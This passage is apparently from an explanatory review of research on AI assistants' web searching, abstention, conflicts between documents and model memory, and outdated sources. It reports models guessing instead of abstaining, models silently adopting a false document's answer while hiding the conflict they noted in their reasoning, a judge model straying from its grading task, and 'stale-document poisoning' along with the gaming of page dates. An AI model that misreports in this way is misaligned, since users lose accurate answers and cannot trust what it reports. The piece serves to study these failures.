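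The increase in cost was larger. Xie and colleagues calculate the cost of one response as

g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generates, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. They add up the cost of all responses and divide by the number of correct ones, counting a proper abstention as correct. This figure doubled on average, from 382 without search to 765 with it. For most models, the most expensive responses were those that answered an unanswerable question, often after repeated searches. With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the researchers raised the limit on searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions improved sharply with the first search and stopped rising after about seven, while the cost per correct response kept going up.

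Adding a line to the instructions that says abstaining is acceptable restores more abstentions than search eliminates. When Xie and colleagues did this with six of the models, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. The average cost of a correct response fell by about a quarter.

Giving the six models a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of a 2025 copy made surprisingly little difference to their answers.

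| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |

Xie and colleagues' test understates the advantage of current documents over outdated ones. They took answerable questions from existing collections, two of which date from 2018 and 2019, so the 2018 copy of the documents already contained many of the answers. Questions about current prices or office-holders would show a much larger difference between the two copies. Even so, the models spent 23% more per correct response with the old copy.

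### Searches in real conversations

The questions people ask assistants are messier than test questions. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched in about 6% of exchanges on ChatGPT and Grok, 5% on DeepSeek and 3% on Claude. Low rates are to be expected, since many exchanges involve no factual question. The rates have been rising. ChatGPT searched more often on travel than on health, although advice on safe doses can change, as hotel prices can.

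Users of different assistants ask different things, so the researchers also sent the same 1,000 messages to one model from each company. Each message had opened a conversation with ChatGPT, and half had triggered a search when first sent, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the factual accuracy of each response on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Messages it searched on | Accuracy with search | Same messages, search turned off | Messages it didn't search on |
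|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Differences like this come partly from the developers' instructions. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, the number of messages on which it searched fell from 634 to 478. That closed about a third of the gap between the two OpenAI models, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves.

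Search made responses from three of the models clearly more accurate. It made Claude's slightly less accurate, though more complete. That drop is too small to mean much, since the judge came within one point of human ratings in only 67% of 30 checks. But if Claude's 825 searches brought no overall gain in accuracy, many of them were probably unnecessary. GPT-5.3-chat's larger gain doesn't prove that it chose better when to search. A model that searches only on the 140 messages that most need it will gain more per search than one that searches on nearly everything, but it may miss many others that also needed a search.

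Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search, because the responses written without a search scored highest. But the messages the models answered without searching may have been easier. To find cases where a model should have searched but didn't, researchers would have to make the models search on these messages too and check whether the responses improved. The judge scoring the responses would also need current information, because a judge that relied on its own memory could accept an outdated passport fee as correct.

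### How often models guess

If an assistant can't search, or doesn't, it can still avoid a wrong answer by abstaining. A test of factual recall from a benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures how often models guess instead. The firm calls the result a hallucination rate and defines it as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

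The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It doesn't measure how many such questions there were.

The rate is high for OpenAI's newest models. At their maximum effort settings, it is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' comparison from around the start of November were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and holds back, at least in part, on about 16, while the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and holds back on about 38.

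GPT-6.2 Astra did poorly at restraint but answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so knowledge and restraint are evidently separate abilities. The rate can also change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The 51% isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

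An assistant that often guesses without a search tool may still search when it has one. Without the tool, GPT-5 mini answered half of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions when it could have abstained. With the tool, it searched on 92% of them. Mistral Small answered slightly more than half without the tool and searched on only 20% with it. The guessing rate matters most when a user has turned search off or a developer never provided it. It can't replace a test of search decisions for the newest models, and the search studies above cover no model more recent than Grok-4.3, from May 2026.

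### Coding agents and software versions

Software manuals are maintained sources, but the right manual depends on which version of the software the user has installed. A function in a library (a package of ready-made code) may take different arguments in version 2 than in version 3. A coding agent, an assistant that writes and runs programs, can get the arguments wrong by remembering version 2 when the user has version 3, or by looking up the newest manual when the user still has version 2.

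*LibEvoBench* (2026) tests what models remember about each version of a software library. In one task, the model is given a function's name and a version number and must reproduce the function's exact arguments without documentation. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a test that runs the finished code. Each of its 316 tasks has an older and a newer set of libraries, because a line that looks valid can still fail if the function changed between versions.

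Developers can also make searching automatic instead of leaving the choice to the model. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a program works out which libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation and gives the model extracts before it writes any code. The extracts include import statements and usage examples but omit explanatory text. This keeps the context short, but the model may miss warnings that a function will soon be removed, which manuals often put in the explanatory text.

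Having documentation doesn't guarantee better code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested an agent on a task that required changing how a program behaved, with and without documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that writes descriptions of existing code. The agent did no better with the documentation, which described what the code currently did. The agent needed to know what the code was supposed to do. This was a single task about a project's own code, so it is weak evidence about manuals for different library versions.

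These designs vary the documentation or the library version, so they don't show whether telling an agent to read the manual first would change its results. An agent could ignore the instruction or read the wrong version's manual. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the instruction. VersionExec would suit this test well, because its paired sets of libraries would show whether the agent had read the manual for the version it was using.

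## When a document contradicts the model's memory, which does the model follow?

When an assistant remembers one passport fee and reads another on GOV.UK, it faces a context-memory conflict. In most of the recent experiments on such conflicts, leading models give the document's answer. How often they do depends on the document's wording, what else is in the context, how well known the fact is and what the user asked for.

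### How researchers create a conflict

Researchers first ask the model a question without a document and record its answer. They then give it a text that contradicts the answer and ask again. The text is usually false, because if the model repeats a falsehood it didn't give the first time, the falsehood almost certainly came from the text, whereas a true answer might have come from memory.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a careful version of this procedure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. Here is one of their examples.

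1. They ask a model who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is. It answers "Demis Hassabis" and writes some background to support the answer.
2. They replace the name with another of the same kind, "Jeff Dean", and have ChatGPT write a passage that presents Dean as the chief scientist.
3. A separate model checks that each passage really supports the name it is meant to support.
4. They show the first model its own background passage and repeat the question. If it no longer answers "Demis Hassabis", they drop the question, because the memory was too weak to test.
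5. They show it only the passage about Dean, repeat the question and let it choose between "Demis Hassabis", "Jeff Dean" and "Uncertain".

Xie and colleagues kept ChatGPT's answers from memory even when they were wrong, since wrong answers also come from the weights. Without documents, ChatGPT got only 45% of the questions right in the larger of the two question sets.

A common way to summarise the results is the memorisation ratio,

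m / (m + c)

where m is the number of answers that match the model's memory and c is the number that match the document. Suppose a model reads 100 contradicting passages, keeps its own answer 4 times, gives the passage's answer 95 times and chooses "Uncertain" once. Its ratio is 4/99, or about 4%.

### Two studies that seemed to disagree

Early experiments suggested that models often ignore what they read. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model who the United States fought in the First World War, it still answered "Germany".

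Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that models readily gave up their own answers. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the earlier study but followed the document about 96% of the time in Xie's, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026).

Both numbers are simplifications. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, models trained on a general set of questions went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on one question set when it saw two false passages. On the same test, GPT-4 followed the passages 91% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 84%. Even so, the two studies clearly reach different conclusions.

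Much of the difference comes from how the false texts were made. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, and the rest may still point to the original answer. Xie and colleagues give the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given this sentence, ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. When a language model writes the whole passage from scratch, every sentence can support the false answer. One such passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a government website, a royal palace and the city's museums.

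Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of text on the same models. When the text had swapped names, the models often kept their own answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. When given the new passages, the models mostly abandoned their own answers. This is the best evidence that how a text is written affects whether models follow it, because Jeripity Venkata's own experiments don't vary the writing. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports the same tendency in 31 models. Replacing a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

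It may be reasonable for a model to reject the sentence about London, because the sentence contains evidence against itself. A careful human reader might also suspect a mistake. Larger models kept their own answers more often when names in the text had been swapped, and Xie and colleagues suggest that these models are better at detecting inconsistencies in a text.

Training also explains part of the difference. Longpre and colleagues gave a model called T5 extra training on sets of questions and answers. In one comparison, its memorisation ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, but 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Much of the model's apparent reliance on memory therefore involved answers from its recent training.

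The passages used in training also mattered. If they often lacked the answer, the model learned to mostly ignore them. When the researchers added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio fell from 27% to 2%. How far a model relies on documents therefore depends partly on its training, which its developer can change.

### When several texts disagree

A web search usually returns more than one page, and some may agree with the model's memory. Xie and colleagues tested this situation by giving a model both passages that supported its original answer and passages that contradicted it.

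| Passages in the context | ChatGPT's memorisation ratio | GPT-4's memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 4% | 9% |
| One for, two against | 30% | 50% |
| One for, one against | 43% | 65% |
| Two for, two against | 63% | 75% |
| Two for, one against | 86% | 91% |

When one passage supported GPT-4's original answer and two contradicted it, GPT-4 still returned to that answer half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Favouring text that fits what the model already knows can be reasonable, but it is harmful when the fact has changed. If one search result gives the new passport fee and another gives the old one, a model that remembers the old fee and has the same bias will lean towards the old fee.

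The order and length of the passages could also affect which answer a model chose. PaLM 2 kept its original answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% of the time when it came second, while order hardly affected GPT-4. When the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 19% of the time, down from 57%. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference, presumably because the model could supply the missing background from memory.

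Older systems behaved similarly. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory when the researchers altered every passage, and that models favoured the original answer when the researchers altered only some passages.

### A false sentence, before and after the model has answered

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions from the larger of Xie and colleagues' two sets. Most are about creative works such as books and films (for example, who directed a film). In the simplest condition, the model is given one false sentence ("The director of this film is...", followed by the wrong name) and then the question. In another, the conversation already includes the model's unaided answer as its earlier reply. The next message says that a new source contradicts this answer, gives the same false sentence and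 repeats the question.

The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The last two columns cover the second condition and compare the third of questions whose subjects have the least-visited Wikipedia pages with the third whose subjects have the most-visited pages.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model has answered | Least-known third, after answering | Best-known third, after answering |
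|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 85% | 54% |

The results in the first column are partly due to ignorance. Without a document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, which means many of the false sentences contradicted an answer that was already wrong. But ignorance can't be the main explanation, because Claude also followed the lone false sentence 98.7% of the time on the best-known third of the questions.

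Jeripity Venkata attributes the lower rates in the second column to the model's commitment to its own answer. That is plausible, but only the second condition tells the model that the sources disagree, and some of the drop may come from that warning. In a further test, the user put everything in one message, including a report of what the model had said before. Claude followed the false sentence 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%, so a user's report of an earlier answer had less effect than an actual earlier turn. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, so its low figure is also less impressive than it looks.

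If an assistant states a passport fee before the user pastes in a page with a different one, it may therefore be more likely to keep its own figure than if it had read the page first. However, the experiment used one-sentence falsehoods about mostly stable facts. A film's director doesn't change, so a source that names someone else is probably wrong, but a page with a different passport fee may be newer than the model's memory.

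### Which facts resist correction?

Once the models had answered, a subject's popularity clearly affected whether four of the five followed the false sentence. Each increase in Wikipedia page views by a factor of about 2.7 was associated with 31% to 40% lower odds of following it. This is expected, since the weights encode frequent facts more strongly. When the false sentence appeared alone, popularity mattered much less, except for Llama.

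Not all models rely more on memory for frequently mentioned facts. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements about the capitals of 218 countries. Of these models, 17 were noticeably more likely to answer from memory when the country was frequently mentioned. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such relationship. It may have seen even the rarer capitals so often that further repetition made no difference.

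Augenstein summarises an experiment on static facts, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Texts that contradicted the models' memory shifted their answers less for changeable facts than for static ones. An assistant needs the opposite, because documents are most useful for facts that change, such as prices and office-holders. Changeability also predicted resistance to the texts better than popularity did.

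The experiment measured how far a text shifted the probabilities of different answers, so a smaller shift doesn't always mean the final answer stayed the same. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often people edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, and found none. But an edit to a film's entry rarely means its director has changed, so edit counts are a weak test of the idea.

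Other evidence suggests that the problem is manageable with current models. The models in Kale's test mostly got changed facts right when given Google results, so they must usually have accepted the newer information, though the questions asked for current facts. Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in real search results, and that artificial test sets exaggerate how often models reject a document. The models in that work made more use of documents that were assertive and to the point, and were less faithful to long ones. A short fee table may therefore be easier for a model to use than the same figure deep inside a long guidance document.

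### How much depends on the instructions?

A user who asks what fee a page lists wants the page's figure, even if it is wrong, so the model should give that figure. If the user asks instead whether the page is right, the model should compare it with something else.

Jeripity Venkata paired each of 100 questions with a false sentence and tested five models on them under two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. The second instruction combined a request to use memory with a warning about errors, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

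In the earlier test, Gemini followed the false sentence 96% of the time after it had answered, but it could evidently ignore the sentence when told to. It deferred by default, not because it couldn't recall the answer. High rates in other studies may have a similar cause. Xie and colleagues, for instance, instructed the models to answer from the evidence they were given.

Telling a model to rely on its memory protects less against false text when the text is more believable. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used questions on which real sources disagree and gave each model passages that agreed with the model's own answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes them to a boulder, Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an absurd one.

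The researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. The table shows how often it gave its initial answer.

| Passage shown to GPT-5.2 | Accuracy when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it absurdly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

GPT-5.2 did far worse here than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test. The two tests used different materials as well as different models, and a passage from a real source, on a question with more than one defensible answer, is harder to dismiss than a single sentence naming the wrong director.

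Memory also affected tasks that should have relied on the document. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its memory. Memory interfered much less when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. This is a reason for assistants to quote their sources, since a model that only has to copy "£102" has less opportunity to substitute a figure from memory.

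Models relied on the passage more when it was repeated several times in the context. Repetition improved their answers when the task was to use the passage, and it distracted them less than a written explanation did when the task was to use memory. But repetition adds no evidence, so a model shouldn't trust a document more because it appears in the context twice.

The same weakness affects models that grade other models' answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage gives dangerous advice on treating a toothache, including sandpaper and motor oil. A model restated the passage, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, even though the answer matched the reference answer and GPT-4o's task was only to check for that match. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with one another.

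Rewording a request can change whether a model follows the document or its memory, even when the task stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a capital and then varied the request. The versions included an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Qwen3-14B, the share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between these two. A single percentage for how often a model follows documents is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

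### Outdated code

This kind of conflict can often arise in software. A library's developers may remove a function after the model's training cutoff, and the model may learn of the change from the user or the manual. It then has to write a different program to use that information, which is harder than repeating a different name.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested this with three small Llama 3 models. They had each model solve short Python exercises and noted which functions it used. They then told it that one of those functions no longer existed and repeated the exercise. For comparison, they also gave the models false statements about capitals and Olympic gold medallists. The table shows how often each model followed what it had just read.

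| Llama 3 model | False capital | False Olympic winner | Removed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 48% | 100% | 5% |
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 95% | 16% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.5% | 77% | 17% |

The largest of the three still used the removed function in about 83% of its programs. Familiarity also had an effect on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, since training data repeats a country's capital far more often than the winner of a particular event. Larger models were more likely to keep their remembered answers on both topics. They relied less on memory when writing code, perhaps because a model needs skill to write a program without a familiar function, even if it accepts the new information.

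The lack of an alternative was only part of the problem. In another version, Bae and colleagues gave the models the name of a new function that did exactly the same job. The 8-billion-parameter model switched completely in 26% of its programs and used both functions in another 14%. When the researchers named no replacement, it avoided the old function in 17%. In both versions, 14% of its programs followed the statement and worked correctly.

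These models are far smaller than those behind current coding agents, and the functions had not actually been removed. Thousands of training examples that use a basic Python function are some evidence against a one-line notice that it is gone. A real manual with examples might have more effect. Still, the results are a reason to check whether an agent's code follows the manual it has just read. Running the program with the installed version of the library will usually expose a call to a removed function, even if the warning had no effect on the agent's code.

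### Memory heads and context heads

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that settle a conflict between memory and a document. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the word the model is currently processing. In 2024, Jin, Cao and colleagues proposed that some heads act mainly as memory heads, which help recall what the model learned in training, and others mainly as context heads, which pass on information from the text it is given. According to Bae and colleagues, disabling selected heads of either kind changed how a model responded to text that contradicted its memory.

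A developer may not be able to make an assistant rely on documents by turning down its memory heads, because the heads' roles don't seem to be fixed. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. A head that favours the document in one prompt may favour memory in another, so adjusting it could have the opposite of the intended effect. Adjusting several heads at once doesn't easily solve the problem, because their combined effect isn't necessarily the sum of their individual effects.

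Bae and colleagues looked for a more general signal with probes, small programs that read a model's activations. Within one type of task, a probe could identify very accurately whether an answer came from memory or from the text. When they trained probes on the capitals and Olympic questions and tested them on code, the best layer in the 8-billion-parameter model gave 81% accuracy, but most layers did no better than guessing, so the signal seems to depend heavily on the subject.

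Changing a model's choice proved harder than detecting it. The researchers altered the activations to push models towards memory or towards the text, but this worked in at most 23% of cases for any model and task, averaged over both directions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two competing answers become clearly distinguishable only in the second half of a model's layers. Developers therefore know where to look, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to control the choice there.

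### Does following a document mean judging it?

A high rate of following documents doesn't show that a model has weighed the evidence and found the documents more reliable than its memory. A model that weighed evidence well would follow true documents and reject false ones, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a lone false sentence 99.1% of the time. It can hardly have followed true sentences much more often. If an assistant answers £102 after reading the GOV.UK page, it would probably have answered £112 had the page contained that figure.

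Irrelevant text can also change which answer a model gives. In one of Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the small model Pythia-2.8B was given a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. It gave the false answer 29% of the time when the question came right after the statement, and 93% of the time when a paragraph about plant cells came between them. The paragraph didn't mention countries, so it can't have made the false capital more believable. In some other models, the same kind of paragraph made the false answer less common.

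In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined whether current models tell the user when a document contradicts their memory. They took difficult multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics and kept only those that all five tested models could answer reliably without help. They then showed the models a realistic document supporting a wrong option. In most cases, the models chose the document's answer. They did so less often on an older test set, where the claims were more obviously false.

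Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's memory. Luo and colleagues call it silent adoption when a model takes the document's answer without mentioning the conflict, and flagged adoption when it mentions the conflict but takes the document's answer anyway. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user, so someone reading only the final answer would not learn about it.

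The researchers also asked the models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the error, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Together, the five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They raised fewer objections to correct documents, so they could partly tell the two kinds apart.

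Judging a page by how plausible it looks is little help with a passport fee. Fees of £94.50, £102 and £112 are all believable, so a page with last year's fee looks as sensible as one with this year's. To choose between them, an assistant has to consider who published each page and when its fee applied.

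## What if the source itself is out of date?

Looking something up can replace a right answer with a wrong one if the source is out of date. A model whose training data runs to June 2026 may well have learned that a British passport costs £102, but still answer £94.50 after finding a page from 2025. Most experiments on conflicts between a model's memory and a source use invented texts, whereas this page was correct for a year, so nothing in its wording looks odd.

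### When an old document spoils a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 real reversals of official guidance or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. In medicine, for example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers to patients whose hearts still pumped normally after a heart attack, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

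Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the old answer and two short texts drawn from dated official sources, one supporting each answer. The researchers first asked a model the question without a text. If it gave the current answer, they showed it the outdated text and asked again. The poisoning rate is

correct answers that turned wrong / correct answers given without a text

A reply also counts as wrong if it is too unclear to be accepted as the current answer. The rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly before it read anything.

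On the medical questions, with no instruction to trust the text, the rate was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers told the models to follow the text wherever it conflicted with their own memory, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A developer who wants an assistant to stick to a company's documents might well give it a similar instruction, and would then need to make sure the documents are current. Without the instruction, falsely labeling the outdated text "most current" also raised Qwen's rate, from 37% to 61%, but made no clear difference to Llama's.

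The table gives poisoning rates for models that had both the instruction and the label. GPT-5.5 probably had them too.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 got at least 92% of the questions right unaided in every field, but reading one outdated text made it abandon 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Its figures for software and platform policy come from only 18 and 15 questions. The lower rates for software fit the earlier experiment, in which small models mostly kept using a function after reading that it no longer existed. Memory seems harder to override in code, which helps protect models from outdated documents but also makes them more likely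 to ignore current ones.

The models followed current texts in 97% to 100% of trials, and doing so corrected nearly every medical answer they had got wrong without them. From memory, the 12 models in the medical part of the study got only 61% to 90% of recent reversals right. An assistant that stopped reading documents to avoid outdated ones would lose this large benefit.

A search often returns old and new pages together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this on models' answers. It used monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find sentences in which a fact had changed, and put both versions in a mock search engine. A model scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying it didn't know and −1 for a wrong answer. Adding the outdated passage to the current one cut performance by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave today's date, each document's last modification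 date and an instruction to prefer the newest information. With only the outdated passage, the models did worse than with no relevant passage, because they confidently gave the old answer instead of saying they didn't know. These were open models from 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better. Still, the harm is much clearer here than in the earlier comparison of 2018 and 2025 copies of Wikipedia, which used many questions whose answers hadn't changed.

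### Why a date isn't enough

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell when a text has expired. They took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old text, question and two possible answers twice, with only the date of the question changed. The old advice still applied on the first date but not on the second.

A perfect model chooses the old answer on the first date and the new one on the second. The researchers subtracted the share of old answers on the second date from the share on the first, which gives 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the date. They then repeated the test with a sentence or small table that explicitly stated when the advice stopped applying.

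| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B made the right switch on 6 of the 50 reversals. With a stated end date, it made all 50.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from dates. That conclusion may be slightly unfair, since dates alone don't show whether a text is still valid. If a text dates from 2019 and the question from 2026, the advice may or may not have changed in between, and a model can tell only if it remembers the change. With a stated end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers' analysis of the two large models' internals supports this, since some of the attention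 heads that carried the effect of the date also helped the models compare ordinary numbers.

Asking a small model whether a text is still current doesn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the text, it gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions it had otherwise answered correctly, even though it had labelled those texts superseded. Qwen2.5 7B mostly labelled the outdated texts "uncertain" and lost about as many correct answers.

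### Sorting search results by date

A developer can try to remove old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, and gave it one current and two outdated documents for each question. It scores each document as

0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document contains explicit wording about supersession

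where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, it lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. (These rates appear to cover every question, including those the model would have got wrong unaided.) Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and the fourth rose slightly. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never picked the current document in any field, which is worse than ignoring dates altogether.

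A page's date can easily mislead. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most page updates are minor, such as a corrected typo, yet reset the "last updated" date. They also found that models respond to such dates. For each search query, they had a model rank 100 passages, then added invented publication dates, with the newest date on the lowest-ranked passage and each higher passage one year older. All seven models tested moved the newer-looking passages up. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries. The shift was modest, since a complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, but a few passages moved by more than 80 places. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but a publisher could still gain some advantage by changing only a page's date.

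### How quickly sources age

How much an assistant should worry about a document's age depends on how quickly documents of that kind go out of date. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have tracked official advice over time and recorded when new evidence made it outdated.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, studies that combine the results of all the trials on a question. Within two years, there were signs that 23% of them needed updating, and within 5.5 years, that half did. For 7%, the signs appeared before the review was published. Clinical guidelines last about as long. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a study by Shekelle and colleagues in which 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but half were out of date after 5.8.

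Reviews and guidelines age differently. The formula e^(−rt), which gives the share still valid after t years at a constant rate of change r, fits the reviews well. If half of them last 5.5 years, r is about 0.126, and 22% should need updating within two years, close to the actual 23%. For the guidelines, the same calculation predicts that only 65% would still be valid after 3.6 years, well below the actual 90%. Few guidelines expired early, but another 40% expired over about the next two years. An assistant can therefore be fairly confident in a guideline from last year but should look for a replacement for a five-year-old one.

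A document's contents can be older than its publication date suggests. A systematic review, for example, covers only evidence available when its authors last searched for it. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median gap of eight months between the last search and publication, and only 47% of the abstracts gave the search date.

 

Plain-language versions of guidelines lag further behind the evidence than the guidelines themselves. In *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025) examined 49 booklets that explain guidelines to patients. A median of 36 months passed between the search for evidence and the booklet's publication, and most of that time went by before the guideline itself came out.

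A document's age also doesn't show whether anyone still maintains it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* that 64.3% of 8,477 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews, had never been updated. Some of these may still be current because no important new study has appeared. But Cochrane doesn't routinely state whether it considers the evidence conclusive, so a reader can't easily tell a settled review from a neglected one.

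Links also break over time. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of those from 2023. On government sites, 21% of pages had at least one broken link, though only 6% of all links were broken. A link that an assistant takes from a government page it has just read will therefore usually work, whereas one it remembers from training may be years old.

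An outdated page that still loads is harder to notice than a dead link. Chapekis and colleagues didn't count pages whose content had changed, so their figures can't show how common outdated pages are. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that the Wayback Machine holds copies of roughly 15% of otherwise dead pages. But an archived copy stays as it was on the day of capture, and the original owner can't add a warning to it.

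### Do living guidelines solve the problem?

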